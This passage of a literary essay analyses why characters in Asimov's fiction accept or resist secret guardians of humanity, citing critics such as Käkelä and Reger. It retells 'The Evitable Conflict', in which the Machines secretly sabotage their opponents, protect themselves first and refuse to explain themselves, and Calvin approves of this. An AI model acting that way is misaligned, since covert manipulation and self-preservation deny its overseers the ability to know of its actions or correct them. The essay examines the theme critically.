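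Byerley has learned that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions. He plans to outlaw the Society and to make every executive and technical specialist swear that he isn't a member, even though this will mean giving up some civil liberties.

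Susan Calvin, the robot expert, tells him that the plan won't work because his theory is wrong. When an executive disobeys a Machine, his disobedience becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine then adjusts its answer just enough that, if he disobeys again, the result is still the best available, so disobedience can't be causing the failures. Calvin believes that the Machines are causing them on purpose, to move their opponents out of important jobs while doing no more harm than necessary. One man, for example, loses his factory but finds other work.

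Calvin reasons that the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity. Since their destruction would do humanity great economic harm, they protect themselves first. Byerley had asked a Machine about the failures, and it had answered that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that the Machine has an explanation but won't give it, because people would be unhappy and humiliated to learn how completely it is managing their future.

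Byerley objects that this would make the Society right and mean that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, war and economic forces that nobody understood. He says, "How horrible!" and she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!"

The two of them are discussing the same guardian with the same evidence. The Machines have neither confessed nor offered anyone a choice, and Calvin says that no one can stop them. These facts are the same for both people, so they can't explain why only one is horrified. Calvin's approval also shows that a character in Asimov's fiction can accept a guardian that has refused to explain itself, so the exact match in the table can't be a general rule.

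Byerley heads the world's government and has just discovered that the Machines are really running it, whereas Calvin has spent her life among robots and generally prefers them to people. An earlier story in the book leaves open whether Byerley is himself a robot. If he is, even a robot can be appalled by the Machines' control. Byerley compares the Machines with people governing themselves, while Calvin compares them with famine, slumps and wars.

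As the table shows, people in these books accept a guardian when they expect something much worse without him, and resist when they think they could manage perfectly well alone. Darell believes that without its guardians the First Foundation would be free and could build the Empire by itself. Seldon believes that without Daneel's help there will be thirty thousand years of barbarism. Trevize expects a fairer Second Empire when he argues with Branno, but by the end of *Foundation and Earth* he is thinking about conquest by aliens.

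This explanation covers more of the cases than any other, including Calvin's, but its weakness is that people may form their view of the alternative after deciding how they feel about being guided. A man who can't bear the thought of being controlled has a strong motive to believe he would do well on his own. Someone who has already chosen Galaxia will be just as motivated to find a danger that only Galaxia can meet.

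### From *Astounding* to the best-seller list

Asimov wrote the scene on the Moon nearly forty years after the hunt for the Second Foundation, and his circumstances had changed a great deal by then. But he had already imagined a machine that guides humanity in secret and wins someone's approval in "The Evitable Conflict", which appeared in *Astounding* in June 1950, five months after the last instalment of the hunt and under the same editor. He also kept writing about resentment, and four of the five hostile cases in the table come from novels he published in 1982 or later.

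The passage of time better explains which guardian came last and how readers were meant to see the guardians' opponents. In the 1940s Asimov was writing for John W. Campbell, who wanted science fiction to serve as thought experiments about society. Campbell's motto for a technical civilisation was that there must be a better way of doing things. Käkelä finds a constant sense of emergency in the stories of this period. Disaster is always imminent, one clever man sees it coming, and there is no time for slower, more democratic methods, so the emergency justifies whatever he does. Preem Palver's defence of the staged defeat fits this pattern, since the Plan was in danger and he had limited time to save it.

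By the 1980s Asimov was writing long novels for Doubleday. In his foreword to *Nadace a Země*, the Czech edition of *Foundation and Earth*, he recalls that *Foundation's Edge* spent twenty-five weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list and that Doubleday at once signed him up for more novels. He had two popular series on sale at the same time, which gave him a commercial reason to join them, and Daneel was an obvious link. This helps explain why Daneel is waiting on the Moon, but it doesn't determine how Trevize should receive him. Asimov may have avoided having Trevize attack Daneel because readers fond of the robot would probably have disliked it, but this is a guess, and the foreword doesn't mention it.

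Reger concentrates on politics. Asimov published his early stories while governments were founding and building up the United Nations, and he had high hopes for world government. But by 1975 he was calling the United Nations "a rather despicable forum" for national ambitions. Science fiction had also become more suspicious of progress and more interested in human failings. Reger sees the results in the First Foundation, which is rational and heroic in the early books but warmongering in the later ones.

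Darell, who opposes the Second Foundation, is a grieving widower who wants people to control their own lives. He lives in a small republic that readers have been cheering on for three books. Branno has nearly the same opinion of the Second Foundation, but she commands the strongest fleet in the galaxy and wants to use it. Asimov didn't have to refute Darell's argument, because giving it to someone more dangerous was enough to make it less attractive.

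Reger also stresses how much stayed the same, so his account of the change should not be overstated. He compares Daneel with the Machines of 1950 because both are paternal figures who lead humanity towards unity whether it likes it or not. Asimov distrusted human judgement at both the beginning and the end of his career. The early Foundation stories had no robots because Asimov was keeping them separate from his robot series, so the novels can't show how Darell's generation would have reacted to a robot.

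### Guardians behind guardians

Käkelä (2017), in *The Cowboy Politics of an Enlightened Future*, a summary of his doctoral dissertation, treats guardianship as one of the main themes of Asimov's career. He defines it as the constant management of humanity's course by enlightened heroes or other powers. He finds that the stories regularly show managed people losing some of their freedom, which causes tension and resentment. Yet the stories frequently end with the conclusion that the guardians must stay secret and stand outside the society they manage, rather than with a call for democracy.

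This finding makes the two reactions look less different. The First Foundation tries to destroy its guardians and Trevize lets his continue, but the result for everyone else is much the same, because in both cases the guardians survive and the public knows nothing about them. The hunt ends with Darell and the others on Terminus wrongly believing that they are free. The meeting on the Moon ends with a handful of travellers knowing the truth, and nobody suggests telling the rest of the galaxy.

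Käkelä also notes that Asimov's hidden elites often have even better hidden elites above them, which helps explain why hostility is so common in the middle of the saga. Characters who resent one guardian search for it and expose the next, as Gendibal does when his inquiries lead him to Gaia. The sequence had to end somewhere, and Asimov ended it with Daneel. If Trevize had rejected him too, the series would have needed either a galaxy without guardians or another guardian behind Daneel.

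Käkelä's earlier article goes further and argues that Asimov sees no real need to discuss whether the elite's rule is moral, because reason and science seem to guarantee its good intentions. That is a fair description of *Foundation*, the book on which the article concentrates, but it is less true of the later books. Darell, Trevize and even Gendibal all say, more or less, that nobody has the right to do this to them, though they never get their way.

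Donald Palumbo uses chaos theory to interpret the series in a 2002 book that Käkelä discusses briefly. He finds that Asimov's plots repeat themselves like fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole, as each frond of a fern looks like a small fern. Guardianship and disguise are among the recurring motifs. Käkelä finds this interpretation insightful but rather conventional.

Disguise recurs in the saga. The Mule, Gaia's agent Novi and Daneel all pass as someone else, and the First Speaker spends months posing as a plump trader who talks with his mouth full. On the way to Trantor, Arcadia wonders whether the trader is an unwitting tool of the Second Foundation, "as helpless as she herself", and she later feels terribly guilty for putting him in danger.

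A pattern that appears in both the hunt and the acceptance can't explain why they turned out differently, but there is one exception to it. Darell's group never knowingly meets the First Speaker. Turbor interrogates him aboard a warship, but knows him only as Palver, decides that he is harmless and vouches for him to the admiral. By contrast, Seldon and Trevize each talk with Daneel after he has stopped pretending to be someone else.

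### Did the plots need it this way?

A much simpler explanation is that Asimov needed a hunt in one book and an ending in the other. The last story of the trilogy is a mystery, and it gets its suspense from the wrong answers that Munn, Anthor and Darell give in turn. Turbor laughs at how they keep putting up straw men to knock down. Asimov needed characters who badly wanted to find the Second Foundation so that someone would give those wrong answers.

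*Foundation and Earth*, by contrast, follows Trevize as he tries to learn why he chose Galaxia, so it has to end by telling him. A fight with Daneel would have started a new plot in the last few pages. Daneel could also explain twenty thousand years of history in one conversation, but only if his visitors listened.

Much of this is true, and it fits an oddity in Trevize's behaviour. On Terminus he risked his life by challenging the Seldon Plan in front of the council and then telling Branno, who had arrested him, that hidden guides were at work. On the Moon he learns about a much older and more powerful guide and shows no interest in telling anybody. His argument about aliens explains why Galaxia might be useful but has no bearing on his old objection to being guided in secret. A novelist hurrying to finish might well leave such a gap.

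Still, Asimov had more freedom in plotting than this suggests. A mystery needs curious characters, but they don't have to be hostile. Pelorat spends a lifetime looking for Earth without wishing anyone harm, and Asimov could have written the search for the Second Foundation around a scholar like him. Asimov could also have ended *Foundation and Earth* with a refusal, because Daneel was dying and needed a child's brain, which was a dramatic reason to say no.

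The needs of the plot are compatible with the characters' motives as explanations, though the motives compete with each other. Once Asimov had decided on a hunt, he still needed a reason that readers would believe, and he chose the wish not to be controlled. He gave Trevize fear of something worse as a reason for acceptance. Darell comes close to noticing that an author has arranged events. When the Second Foundation collapses so neatly at the end of the war, he reflects that the invincible enemy has fallen "like book-villains", and he doesn't like it.
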